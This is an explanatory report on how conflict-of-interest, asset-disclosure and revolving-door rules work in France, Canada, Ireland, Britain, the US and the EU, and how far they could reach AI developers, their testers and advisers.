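# Overseeing conflicts of interest, asset disclosure and staff movement at AI developers

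## What do conflict-of-interest rules do, and who runs them?

Conflict-of-interest rules are laws, codes and procedures meant to keep people's private interests out of decisions they make on behalf of others. Governments wrote most of them for their own ministers, legislators, judges and civil servants. The rules rely on three main tools: declarations of what officials own and do outside work, limits on moves between public and private jobs, and public registers of lobbying. Some countries have one independent authority run all three, while others divide the work among committees, departments and advisers. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, fall mostly outside these arrangements, even though they lobby governments, sell to them and hire from them. This section explains what the tools do, as a first step towards judging whether they could work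 on developers and on the people who test and advise them.

### A risk, not an offence

The usual starting point is the definition in the guidelines that the OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote for its members' public services. Officials have a conflict of interest when their private interests could improperly influence how they do their jobs. If those interests have in fact compromised the performance of a duty, the OECD prefers to call the result misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption. The OECD (2026) reviewed the guidelines and concluded that they needed no revision in the short to medium term, though a lack of monitoring and enforcement was hampering them in practice.

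*Preventing and Managing Conflicts of Interest in the Public Sector* (2020), a guide for G20 governments from the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, uses the example of a share in a family farm. An official who regulates communications companies can normally own the share without any conflict. An agriculture inspector who owns it has a potential conflict from the first day in the job, and an actual one when the farm comes up for inspection. A conflict depends on both the official's interests and their duties, so nobody can identify one from a list of holdings alone. Most systems also ask officials to avoid apparent conflicts, which look real to outsiders but are not, because they damage public trust about as much as real ones. The interest can also be non-financial or belong to someone else, such as a friendship, a seat on a charity's board or a spouse's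 shares.

An inspector who owns a farm they are due to inspect has not committed an offence, unless a specific rule forbids owning it. Failing to report the conflict may be an offence. Inspecting the farm anyway is almost always a serious breach, and it can be a crime in the United States and Romania.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply before anything has gone wrong, mainly because it is so hard to show afterwards that anything did. In *The Effectiveness of Conflict of Interest Policies in the EU-Member States*, a study for the European Parliament, Demmke, Paulini and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can prove that a conflicted state of mind led to a particular decision. The rules therefore address a person's situation rather than their motive. Demmke and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens people who may have done nothing wrong and fits awkwardly with the presumption of innocence.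 They also warn against stretching the term "conflict of interest" to cover every source of personal bias, which would leave overseers with more to police than they could manage. On that view, a regulator's shares in an AI company are a conflict of interest, but strong opinions about AI are not.

### The three tools

Some conflict-of-interest rules ban something, such as a gift, and others only require people to disclose it. Bolleyer, Smirnova and colleagues built a scale on this difference in *Conflict of Interest Regulation in European Parliaments* and used it to compare 27 European democracies. On gifts to legislators, a country with no rule scores 0. It scores 1 if legislators may accept any gift but must declare it. A ban on larger gifts scores 2 if legislators don't have to declare smaller ones, and 3 if they do. A total ban scores 4 and leaves nothing to declare. A country that requires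 little disclosure is therefore not necessarily lax, since it may have banned what other countries require legislators to declare.

**Declarations** are a form of disclosure. An asset declaration formally states what a person owns, owes and earns. An interest declaration covers outside roles, ties and holdings that could bear on the person's duties. Many countries put both on one form, but they serve different purposes. Asset figures help an overseer notice an official who is growing rich faster than a salary allows, while finding conflicts requires information about the official's connections. A list of houses, for instance, reveals little about conflicts unless the official must also report who sold them. The World Bank, OECD and UNODC recommend asking about options to buy shares later, debts that other people owe the official, the source of each income, and companies that the official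 controls through someone else.

Officials may have to declare their interests before appointment, every year or two in office, and again on leaving. Many systems also require them to report new conflicts at once, since these can arise between filings. Declaring a conflict does not resolve it, so an official who has declared shares in a bidder must still stay out of decisions about the contract.

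**Revolving-door rules** are mostly preventive and cover the movement of people between public bodies and the companies those bodies regulate, fund or buy from. Officials may favour a company while still in office because they hope to work there, and the OECD notes that negotiating future employment while in office is widely regarded as a conflict of interest. After leaving, they may lobby former colleagues, use confidential information, or switch sides on a matter they handled for the state. People who move from a company to a public body may still feel loyal to their former employer, and sometimes hold shares or deferred pay that tie their wealth to its performance.

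The standard response is a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving a post during which the law bars certain jobs or contacts. Senior officials in the US executive branch may join a company at once but may not approach their former agency on its behalf for a year, or two years for the most senior. A separate ban on representing the other side in a specific contract, permit or lawsuit lasts as long as the matter does. India is stricter about jobs, and retired officers of the top grade need the government's permission for any commercial employment in their first year out. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), 42 countries, or 70% of those it covers, have cooling-off periods for public officials. Only Estonia, France and Romania impose one on lobbyists who join public bodies they used to lobby.

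**A lobbying register** is ideally a public record of who seeks to influence government, for whom and on what. All 29 countries with a working register in the OECD's data require the name of the lobbyist or the organisation, but only 17 ask what kind of lobbying took place and only 12 ask which law or regulation it concerned. In the countries that don't ask about the law or regulation, a reader can learn that a company lobbies without learning what it wanted. A register also does not forbid anything. The OECD's *Lobbying in the 21st Century* repeats the organisation's earlier warning that a focus on registers alone can crowd out standards for how officials should behave when lobbyists contact them.

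### What happens once a conflict comes to light

Recusal, the lightest common remedy, means the official stands aside from the decision but keeps the interest. It suits occasional conflicts. An official who would have to stand aside every week must either change posts or give up the interest, usually by selling it. The sale must be real, so passing the shares to a brother does not count.

A blind trust is a compromise between keeping assets and selling them. The official hands the assets to an independent manager and still benefits from them, but gives no instructions and may not know what the trust holds. The World Bank, OECD and UNODC caution that blind trusts work only in countries with an established tradition of using them. A waiver is official permission to take part in a decision despite a declared interest, and it makes most sense when the interest is small. A law can also ban certain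 interests outright instead of leaving them to case-by-case judgement. Many countries, for example, forbid regulators to hold any financial interest in the sector they regulate.

In the US, ethics officials compare a senior presidential nominee's draft financial declaration with the duties of the future post. The nominee then signs an ethics agreement that lists the assets they will sell, the positions they will resign from and the matters they will stay out of. Nominees generally have three months after Senate confirmation to comply, and anyone can read the agreement online.

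### Six links, and who holds each

That procedure depends on a chain of six links, which any working scheme needs in some form. The table lists each link and who holds it in the US executive branch, as the World Bank, OECD and UNODC described it in 2020. OGE is the Office of Government Ethics, the central policy body.

| Link | What happens | Who does it in the US executive branch |
|---|---|---|
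| Declare | The official states assets and interests | The official, usually to his or her own agency |
| Verify | A reviewer checks the statement for gaps and conflicts | The agency's ethics official; OGE as well for Senate-confirmed nominees |
| Advise | An adviser recommends a remedy before any harm occurs | The agency's ethics official, with help from OGE on hard questions |
| Publish | The public gets to see declarations, remedies or both | OGE, which posts nominees' ethics agreements |
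| Investigate | An investigator looks into a suspected breach | The agency's inspector general |
| Sanction | Someone with legal power disciplines, fines or prosecutes | The supervisor for discipline; the Department of Justice for civil suits and crimes |

Getting officials to file declarations is the easiest step, and countries do much worse at the later ones. In the OECD's data for 2025, ministers in the member countries that fully monitor filing submitted 95% of their declarations on average. Only 21% of all countries verified at least 60% of the declarations they had received over two years, and 31% issued recommendations within twelve months of detecting a conflict. Fewer than half publish declarations. Among OECD members, 75% have rules that provide for sanctions of graded severity, but only 39% apply them in practice. Only 16% of countries track whether former ministers go into sectors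 they used to regulate. Overall, countries met 85% of the OECD's criteria for written rules and 42% of those for practice.

These figures measure activity and cannot show whether decisions became more honest. A low score can also reflect patchy records. Finland, for example, counts as not tracking staff moves because only some of its ministries track them. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a new scheme for AI developers would be more likely to fail at checking and follow-up than at drafting the form.

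Whether a system is single or divided therefore depends on who holds each link in the chain, and can be a matter of degree. The US system is divided, since OGE had fewer than 80 staff in 2020 and depended on several thousand people in other agencies to run the programme. Argentina has a separate office for each branch of government. Romania and Ukraine each have one specialised body that covers all three branches, and France also concentrates the work in its High Authority for Transparency in Public Life. But a specialised body may hold most of the links and still need a prosecutor or a court for the last one. Bolleyer and colleagues score enforcement and sanctions separately because a country can have criminal penalties for conflicts of interest but no ethics body.

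Demmke and colleagues found oversight across the European Union "extremely fragmented", with ethics commissions, audit bodies, ombudspersons and personnel departments playing overlapping roles. The EU's new anti-corruption directive will require member states to have dedicated and sufficiently independent bodies, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament greenlights EU anti-corruption rules*.

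A single body that handles both advice and enforcement can interpret the rules consistently and run one electronic filing system. But officials may hesitate to bring awkward questions to people who could later punish them, which is why the World Bank, OECD and UNODC suggest putting advice and enforcement in separate sections. An ethics officer inside a department is easier to approach and knows the work better, but may also have to rule on the conduct of their own boss.

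### Three hypothetical cases

How far all this reaches into AI is easiest to see with particular people.

- **The chief executive.** The head of an AI developer owns 20% of a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres. The developer is about to choose a supplier, and that company is one of the bidders.
- **The tester.** An engineer at a government institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Halfway through the tests on one developer's new model, the developer offers him a job.
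- **The former minister.** A politician who was responsible for technology policy left office eight months ago. An AI developer now pays her a monthly fee for advice on dealing with government.

Public-office rules apply at least partly to the tester and the former minister. The tester works for the state, and his job talks are a textbook conflict of interest. The former minister may be subject to a cooling-off period, although a rule that bars only contact with officials would still let her coach the developer's staff privately.

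In the everyday sense, the chief executive has the plainest conflict of the three, since she could enrich herself by steering her employer's money. But the UN Convention against Corruption defines a public official as someone who holds a legislative, executive, administrative or judicial office, who performs a public function or provides a public service under national law, or whom national law otherwise names as an official. Running a private company does not ordinarily meet any of these tests, however much the public depends on its products. In Croatia, a state agency may not do business with a company if one of the agency's public officials owns 0.5% or more of it. The chief executive owns forty times that share, but because she holds no public office, any limit on her has to come from company law, her contract or the developer's own policies.

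## How well does a single statutory authority work?

France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) oversees conflicts of interest, asset disclosure and staff movement from one office. It has a good record on advice and publication but a weaker one on enforcement, and in election years it receives far more declarations than it can check. Canada, by contrast, has separate commissioners for conflicts of interest and for lobbying, while Ireland has one commission that leaves part of the work to parliament.

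### How France built it

Before HATVP, France had two narrower bodies. From 1988 a commission compared the assets of ministers and legislators at the start and end of their terms, and from 1993 ethics commissions reviewed civil servants' moves into companies. In *Douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique*, HATVP's president, Jean Maïa (2026), traces the plan for a single authority to a 2012 report in which a commission under the former prime minister Lionel Jospin proposed merging the two.

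Weeks later, in December 2012, the news site Mediapart reported that the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, had kept a secret Swiss bank account. Cahuzac, whose job included fighting tax fraud, denied it to parliament and then admitted it on 2 April 2013. Three weeks later the government put a bill before parliament, and the laws creating HATVP date from October that year.

Those laws gave HATVP the declarations, along with the later careers of ministers and heads of large local governments. Parliament then kept adding duties.

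| Function | Start | Who it covers | Activity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset and interest declarations | 2013 | About 18,000 officials | 10,362 received, 5,795 checked |
| Opinions on job moves | 2013 for ministers, 2020 for senior civil servants | About 15,000 people | 641 opinions |
| Lobbying register | 2017, under a 2016 law | 3,526 organisations and individuals | 174 checks completed |
| Register of people acting for foreign powers | October 2025, under a 2024 law | Anyone seeking to influence French policy or opinion on a foreign power's behalf | About 50 organisations in contact, five close to registering |

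HATVP does all this with 79 staff and a budget of €12.7 million, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Each law also gave it different powers. For example, it can inspect premises in lobbying cases but not when it checks a minister's declaration. Maïa concedes that this piecemeal growth has made the rules hard to understand.

HATVP's president and twelve other members decide by majority vote. France's three highest courts elect six of the twelve from among their judges, and the government and the presidents of the two chambers of parliament choose the rest. The head of state names HATVP's president, but parliamentary committees can block the choice with three-fifths of the votes cast, as the chair of a 2026 hearing at the Assemblée nationale told the nominee. Members serve six-year terms that cannot be renewed or revoked, and they publish their own assets and interests.

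### One declaration, from filing to prosecutor

A new minister has two months to file two forms. The asset declaration lists property, shares, bank accounts, life insurance, vehicles and debts. The interest declaration covers shareholdings, a partner's job, and any paid work, consulting or board seats from the past five years. The minister must update either form after any substantial change.

HATVP first checks that the forms have arrived. If they have not, it sends reminders, then a formal order, and finally passes the file to a prosecutor. In 2025 it sent 936 reminders and 7 orders, and referred a record 57 people to prosecutors for not filing. Only 58% of asset declarations arrived on time that year, down from 72% in 2024. HATVP attributes part of the fall to its campaign to find officials who had never filed.

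Next, staff compare the contents with earlier declarations, public sources and four tax databases, which cover bank accounts, life insurance and property, among other things. To get records from a bank, they have to go through the tax administration. In 2025, they also put questions to 76% of the officials they checked. Just over half of the declarations they checked needed correcting. Only five checks led HATVP to report a suspected offence, four concerning assets and one concerning interests. That could mean that most officials are honest or that the checks miss well-hidden wealth.

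When staff find a possible conflict, HATVP recommends a remedy such as recusal. It did so for 38.6% of the officials it checked. It can also order a minister to end a conflict, and can publish that order, but it cannot force a resignation. For legislators, the separation of powers limits it to alerting the leadership of their chamber.

Staff then black out details such as home addresses and relatives' names, and post the minister's two forms online. They also post legislators' interests, but anyone who wants to see legislators' assets must visit a prefecture, the state's local office, and only about twenty people a year do. Most civil servants' forms stay confidential.

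When ministers leave office, they file a second asset declaration with a summary of the income they have earned since the first. HATVP staff look for growth in wealth that this income cannot explain, and HATVP can report it to a prosecutor. Exposure can end a career long before any trial, and several ministers resigned after HATVP reported missing or undervalued assets, according to Mediacités' *Probité des élus* (2026). The most recent was Caroline Cayeux, who left the government in November 2022.

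### Permission for the next job

The former minister in the earlier example, who advises an AI developer eight months after leaving office, would have needed HATVP's opinion before taking the work. In France, the duty to seek this opinion lasts five years, though after the third year HATVP assesses only the risk of foreign influence. HATVP would ask whether she had supervised the company, signed contracts with it or taken decisions about it in her last three years in office, because joining it could then be a crime. It would also ask whether she was likely to pressure former colleagues.

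HATVP can clear a move, clear it with conditions or block it. Of the requests it could consider in 2025, it cleared 20.3% outright, cleared 76.7% with conditions and blocked 3%. It was stricter with former ministers, blocking three of their 30 proposed moves. Opinions on moves into the private sector took 47 days on average, against a limit of two months. A move is automatically approved if HATVP doesn't respond in time, but it met every deadline that year.

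The conditions are binding, but HATVP has few ways to check that people follow them. It can ask the person for proof but has no legal basis for questioning the new employer or the old department. In 2025 it set up a small unit to search public sources instead. Since three-quarters of its opinions rely on conditions, this is a more serious weakness than the low refusal rate. A company could hire a former regulator on the promise that she will not contact her old office, and HATVP would probably learn of a breach only if evidence of it appeared in public sources.

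### Canada and Ireland

Oversight can be statutory without being assigned to a single authority, as in Canada. Its Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner and its Commissioner of Lobbying each have their own act of parliament and are independent of the government. The Senate has its own ethics officer. Under the Conflict of Interest Act, officials give the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner a full confidential report, and the public sees a summary without amounts. Maïa suggests that France consider something similar.

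A former Canadian minister has to deal with both commissioners. The Conflict of Interest Act limits which employers she can join for two years, while the Lobbying Act restricts her lobbying for five. The five-year rule has an odd gap, because it bans her from all lobbying as a consultant but lets her lobby as a company's employee if lobbying is not a significant part of her work.

In *Modernizing the Lobbying Act*, the lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger (2026), proposed 21 changes to a parliamentary committee in March 2026, including closing that gap. A similar threshold lets employers stay off the register until their staff's lobbying adds up to a significant part of one job. Bélanger would make registration the default, with narrow exemptions. She would also require lobbyists to name anyone outside government who gives substantial money for the lobbying, and to report every written or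 spoken communication with senior officials about a registrable matter, whoever started it. She currently cannot impose fines, and she can ban people from lobbying only after a court has convicted them of an offence under the Act. She asks for the power to fine and for a wider power to impose temporary bans.

Two of Bélanger's other requests address problems that come from having a separate office. The Lobbying Act lets her refer suspected breaches of other laws only to a "peace officer", in practice the police. She wants to be able to refer cases to whichever authority is responsible, including provincial lobbying regulators. She also wants a funding mechanism that protects her office's independence.

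Ireland's system is closer to France's, in that it gives most of the work to one body but makes an exception for parliament. A 2001 law created the Standards in Public Office Commission, which oversees officials' declarations of interests, political donations and election spending. Since 2015 the commission has also run the lobbying register and a one-year limit on lobbying by former ministers and senior officials, which it can waive. Complaints about ordinary legislators, however, go to a committee of their own chamber.

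### The case for one authority

The best argument for pooling is that the same facts matter to several tools. A minister's shares, her next employer and that employer's lobbying may be connected, and separate bodies would each see only part of the picture. HATVP's staff can consult a person's past declarations and the results of other checks, and the new research unit serves the whole authority. But France has not taken full advantage of pooling. Officials still list some holdings on two forms, which Maïa wants to merge.

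Access to outside records may matter more than combining functions in one authority. According to HATVP's comparison of European bodies, Romania's National Integrity Agency can override bank secrecy, and any public or private body it questions must answer within 30 days. HATVP covers more functions but has weaker rights to information.

A single authority should also rule more consistently, because the same members decide on ministers, their advisers and senior civil servants. But consistency is of limited use to people who cannot see the reasoning, and HATVP was slow to set it out. Its 2025 report was the first to arrange its rulings on job moves by theme, according to an HATVP press summary (2026). The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld HATVP in five of the seven challenges to its rulings decided in 2025. HATVP lost one of the other two because the Constitutional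 Council had struck down part of the underlying law.

The third advantage is that citizens and journalists can send complaints to one place without having to work out which body is responsible. This is convenient, but it is a weak reason to merge institutions because few people use it. In 2025, HATVP received 37 reports about declarants. Sixteen concerned people whose situation it had already examined or was examining, and seven led to new checks. It also received nine reports about lobbying, six of which led to checks.

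France does well by international standards. Maïa cites OECD figures showing that it meets 78% of the criteria for conflict-of-interest rules in practice, against an average of 45%, and 89% of those for lobbying, against 38%. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much is due to having a single authority rather than to detailed laws or political attention. Maïa also acknowledges that public trust in officials has not risen significantly.

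### The case against

**Overload** is the objection with the most evidence. HATVP's caseload follows the electoral calendar. In 2020, a year of municipal elections, it received about 17,100 declarations and checked the equivalent of 14% of them. In 2025, with no scheduled elections, it checked the equivalent of 56%. Public Sénat's *Transparence de la vie publique* reports that Maïa expected another 17,000 declarations from the 2026 municipal elections alone and said that 6,000 checks in a year had stretched his staff to the limit.

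When a single authority holds several duties, one duty can take staff from another. Pooling does not add to the work of reading declarations, since a divided system would have to read the same ones. HATVP had to build the foreign-influence register without a matching increase in resources, and for part of 2025 it cut back on formal action against lobbyists who broke the rules. A lobbying commissioner with a separate budget would not have had to choose between the two. An existing authority that took on AI developers would probably have the same problem unless its funding increased to match.

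**Weak sanctions** are a fair criticism of HATVP but not of single authorities in general. If an official ignores its orders to file, HATVP can currently only refer the case for prosecution. When the government presented two bills to reform the authority in November 2026, it told reporters that the few resulting penalties mostly came years after the person had left office. According to Boursorama's *Le gouvernement veut réformer la Haute Autorité*, the reform would let HATVP fine officials up to €500 a day once they had missed both the legal deadline and a further month's notice. The fine would replace criminal penalties for not filing, but lying on a declaration would remain a crime.

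Parliament is due to debate the bills in early 2027. The bills don't give HATVP a right to get answers from the people and companies it questions, a power Maïa considers very important. Critics think the plan already goes too far. In RTL's *Une "précision maladive"* (2026), the commentator François Lenglet attacked it as typical of French bureaucracy taking things to extremes.

Legislation determines whether an authority can impose sanctions, and other countries' laws differ on this. Croatia's conflict-of-interest commission collects and checks declarations and can itself impose fines of about €530 to €5,300. Ireland's commission can fine former officials up to €25,000 for breaking the one-year limit on lobbying. Canada's lobbying commissioner, who has a much narrower job than HATVP, cannot fine anyone.

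Maïa argues that HATVP could impose a daily fine without reorganising, because the fine only presses people to comply. A power to punish past breaches would complicate matters, because the same body would both investigate and punish. Several French regulators leave such punishment to a separate sanctions committee.

**Capture** is harder to assess, because nothing in HATVP's published record shows that it has happened. The worry is that whoever controls a single authority controls everything it does. Fixed terms and court-elected members make that difficult in France, though the head of state still names the president of the authority that checks his or her own ministers. Ireland reserves four of its commission's six seats for holders of other posts, such as the Ombudsman and the state auditor.

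Money and legislation are the more obvious routes to influence. French legislators, who file declarations with HATVP, also vote on its budget and powers every year or so. Dividing the work among several bodies would not remove that weakness, as Bélanger's request for protected funding suggests. It would only mean that a hostile government had to weaken several bodies instead of one.

France has only partly solved the problem of **distance from daily work**. Most civil servants never deal with HATVP. Their managers judge a proposed move, consult an ethics adviser if in doubt, and turn to HATVP only if serious doubt remains. If the government tester in the earlier example worked in France and held no senior post, his manager would be the first to review his move to the AI developer. Of the 603 opinions HATVP gave on civil servants and other public employees in 2025, 27 were on cases referred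 this way.

The arrangement relies on managers to refer cases to HATVP. Élise Untermaier-Kerléo, who heads an association of local ethics advisers, says in an interview in HATVP's annual report that advisers should be able to refer serious doubts themselves when a manager has not. Other managers, by contrast, have referred cases in which they had already identified a definite risk, sometimes a criminal one, because they wanted HATVP to confirm it.

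HATVP also relies on others to tell it whom it oversees. When it examined hospital managers and local politicians in 2025, it found many who had never filed a declaration. Many local authorities had also failed to report which politicians held delegated powers, although the law requires it. An authority for AI developers would face the same difficulty, since only the companies would know which of their staff approve a model's release or choose its outside testers.

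## How well does oversight divided among several bodies work?

Britain, the United States and the European Union all divide oversight of conflicts of interest among several bodies. Much of the advice comes from people who know the work well, which is an advantage over a central authority such as France's HATVP. But few of these bodies can do much when someone ignores their advice, because the government or institution whose own people are being overseen usually makes the final decision.

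### How Britain vetted job moves

Until October 2025, British ministers and the most senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) about jobs they wanted after leaving government. The committee applied the Business Appointment Rules, which date from 1975 and belong to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The rules address the usual risks of the revolving door, including jobs given as a reward for past favours (Allott 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

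A former minister had to apply to ACOBA before taking any job in her first two years out of office. ACOBA asked her old department about its dealings with the company and sent her a letter of advice. In the letter, it usually set conditions, such as a ban on lobbying the government, and could advise her to wait some months before starting. ACOBA published the letter once she had taken the job. If she ignored the advice, ACOBA could say so publicly, but it could not stop her.

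In 2025, ACOBA questioned the former prime minister Boris Johnson about his links to two companies, Better Earth and Bia Advisory. He neither cooperated nor denied the allegations, so the committee's interim chair reported a breach to the Cabinet Office. Doverty wrote in *Correspondence from ACOBA to the Cabinet Office* that it was up to the government, as owner of the rules, to decide what to do about it. This is why critics called the system toothless. HATVP's conditions are at least binding, and it can block a move.

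### Who took over from ACOBA

The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025 and divided its work. On the same day it launched the Ethics and Integrity Commission (EIC), which replaced an older advisory body, the Committee on Standards in Public Life. The resulting system looks like this:

| Body | Who it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards | Ministers and former ministers | Advises on new jobs; investigates suspected breaches of the Ministerial Code |
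| Civil Service Commission | Directors general and above, with equivalent diplomats and special advisers | Advises on new jobs; is due to audit departments' decisions on lower grades |
| Government departments | All other civil servants | Decide on new jobs |
| Ethics and Integrity Commission | The whole public sector | Reviews the system and advises on codes of conduct; takes no individual cases |
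| House of Commons and House of Lords | Their own members | Run separate codes and disciplinary systems |

Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). The government tester in the earlier example would probably be too junior for the Commission to consider his application, so his own department would decide on his move to the AI developer.

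In July 2025, a minister told parliament that the government wanted one commission to oversee civil servants from recruitment to departure (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system* (Markson, 2025) reports that the change also removed party politicians from decisions about civil servants. Some of ACOBA's members had been political nominees.

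Former ministers can also now lose their severance pay if they seriously breach the appointment rules. In *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector*, the UK government presented this as part of the case for abolishing ACOBA. But severance is only three months of a ministerial salary, which is little compared with what a large AI company can pay. Doverty welcomed the reforms but warned that restructuring alone would not be enough, according to Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair*.

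Of the two successors, the Civil Service Commission is better protected because it has a basis in law. The Independent Adviser works under terms of reference in the Ministerial Code, which is the Prime Minister's own document. The adviser, Sir Laurie Magnus, can now open an investigation into a minister without the Prime Minister's permission, but the Prime Minister still decides what happens to that minister.

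The EIC is meant to coordinate this system. Its chair, Doug Chalmers, described its work to the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee in April 2026 (*Propriety, ethics and the wider standards landscape in the UK*, 2026). It convenes the various regulators to share lessons, runs inquiries of its own choosing and writes to the Prime Minister each year about the state of standards. It was due to have about 18 staff by that summer, compared with four and a half at its predecessor. It cannot investigate individuals or make anyone adopt its recommendations. Chalmers told the committee that he had no "teeth", which he thought was right for an unelected body.

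### What the EIC found in its first review

In March 2026, after the scandal over Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the EIC to review lobbying, job moves and financial disclosure. The EIC published 37 recommendations on 9 July, most of them about lobbying. They included a register of everyone who lobbies, not just consultants. By then Starmer was leaving office, and Durrant, in *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*, urged his successor to act on the recommendations quickly.

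The EIC found that the rules on job moves still lacked meaningful sanctions, with breaches leading to little more than bad press. It heard evidence that the rules would not be legally enforceable unless the government was prepared to use criminal penalties. It recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions, including some against employers, and publish a central register of people and companies in serious breach. Penalties for employers would matter for AI developers because a company that sells to the government has more to lose from a breach than a former official who has already changed jobs.

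The EIC also asked for better coordination between the bodies that administer the rules, nine months after the government divided the work between them.

The EIC did not recommend legal enforcement because it feared this would deter talented people from joining the public sector. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, replied in *The lobbying review* (2026) that the government arguably should not employ people put off by clear and fair rules. France's HATVP has binding powers but blocked only 3% of the moves it considered in 2025, so enforceable rules need not stop people from leaving government. That figure does not measure how many people never joined because of the rules, which was the EIC's concern.

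The EIC was less worried about financial disclosure. It thought the principles were adequate but the processes needed work, according to a summary of its covering letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026). Ministers have to give the same information more than once, and departments use their own forms. The EIC recommended less duplication, better technology and an easier way for the public to find and understand officials' declared interests.

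Spotlight on Corruption also wanted lower thresholds. MPs must declare a shareholding only if it is worth more than £70,000, exceeds 15% of the company or might reasonably be thought to influence them. The threshold for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly is £25,000. Ministers must also declare smaller holdings that are relevant to their department's work. A minister could therefore keep £60,000 of shares in an AI developer off the public record if nobody thought them relevant, which is a risky judgement when so many departments buy or regulate AI.

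The government has been slow to respond. In April 2026 the standards minister, Baroness Anderson, told the same Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that she would aim to answer Ethics and Integrity Commission (EIC) reports within about six weeks, but expected to answer this one in the autumn. The EIC's first annual letter, on 13 October, acknowledged progress but urged the government to speed up reform. On 22 October, fifteen weeks after the report was published, Chalmers wrote in the EIC's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed" and that the lobbying proposals were with the Prime Minister.

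### The United States and the Sacks waivers

In the US executive branch, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) leaves most of the daily work to ethics officials inside each agency. Each agency's head appoints its chief ethics official.

Congress runs its own ethics system. The Constitution lets each chamber punish its members, and each has an ethics committee with equal numbers from the two main parties. The even split stops the majority from using the committee against its opponents, but also lets either party block a case.

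Dividing oversight affects what the rules say as well as who applies them. A federal law makes it a crime for executive officials to take part in government matters that affect their own financial interests, but it does not apply to members of Congress. An official who owns shares in an AI developer would risk prosecution for working on a rule that affects the company, while a senator with the same shares would face only the Senate's own rules.

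Under an exception in the criminal law, the person who appointed an official, or someone acting for that person, can issue a waiver after deciding that the official's interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Whoever issues the waiver should consult OGE where practicable, but OGE cannot veto it.

President Trump's administration used this power for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked part-time and kept his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reports that he and the firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings after his appointment, of which at least $85 million was his own.

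On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived the remaining conflicts. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI, Crypto Czar* quotes the memo, which covers "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In US ethics law, that phrase means rules and policies for a whole industry, not a contract or investigation involving a named company. A second waiver, for AI, followed within a few months.

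The White House formally defends the waivers on the legal finding that Sacks's remaining holdings were too small to be likely to affect his work. His sale of large holdings before the first waiver supports that finding to some extent. There is also a reasonable argument for some flexibility, because Congress created a special category of temporary government employee so that agencies could use outside experts who keep their other jobs, and few people who understand AI investment have no money in it.

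Critics doubted the finding. In a letter to OGE on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside government could verify the facts in the crypto waiver. According to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, critics were still arguing in December 2025 that the paperwork gave him "carte blanche" to shape policy while he kept hundreds of technology investments. He was then still the White House's AI and crypto adviser.

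A waiver can remove the legal risk to an official, but it cannot stop a company from using his position to promote itself. Loizos (2025) reports in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that when the AI start-up Vultron announced it had raised $22 million, it advertised Craft Ventures as a firm co-founded by the White House's AI adviser.

The law also limits temporary employees like Sacks to 130 days of work in any 365. The limit matters because the looser rules for temporary staff make sense only if they really are temporary. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published a letter in which senators asked Sacks how many days he had served, but as members of the minority they could not compel him to answer.

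The procedure seems to have run much as the law allows. Sacks sold some assets, a lawyer reviewed the rest, and the resulting memo became public. The weakness is that the lawyer worked for the president who had chosen Sacks. In France, a presidential adviser has to file declarations with HATVP, which can recommend that the adviser stay out of certain decisions. HATVP does not work for the president, though it might have been no stricter with Sacks.

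### The EU's ethics body

Each European Union institution had its own ethics rules and largely policed itself. In December 2022, Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, in the Qatargate investigation into alleged bribery by foreign governments. In June 2023, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a body to set minimum ethics standards for all the institutions.

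Eight EU institutions, including the Parliament, the Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank, agreed in 2024 to create a joint body for ethical standards. Each institution would appoint one senior representative, and five independent experts would join them. The body would write common standards on matters such as gifts, outside jobs and declarations of interests. The experts could also give opinions on individuals' written declarations if asked, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament signs up for new EU Body for Ethical Standards*.

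The body would have no power to investigate anyone or impose penalties, so it could not have investigated Kaili. Of the six links in the first section, verification, investigation and sanctions would stay with each institution. The body would help write the form and sometimes advise on what people put in it.

A majority of the Parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee opposed even this. To take part, the Parliament first had to change its rules of procedure, partly to settle how it would choose its representative and handle conflicts of interest within the body itself. On 14 May 2025 the committee rejected the changes by 17 votes to 13. Eunews (2025) reports that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, voted with parties further to the right. The vote went against a commitment by the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, also a member of the EPP.

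The EPP had opposed the agreement from the start. In 2024 it called the deal "poorly negotiated" and tried to have the committee reject it, according to the European Business Review, but lost by 15 votes to 12. Elections that June moved the Parliament to the right. In an April 2025 budget vote, the EPP and the groups to its right defeated the body's supporters by 289 votes to 283, which Table.Media's *Inter-institutional ethics authority* (2025) treated as a sign of what was to come.

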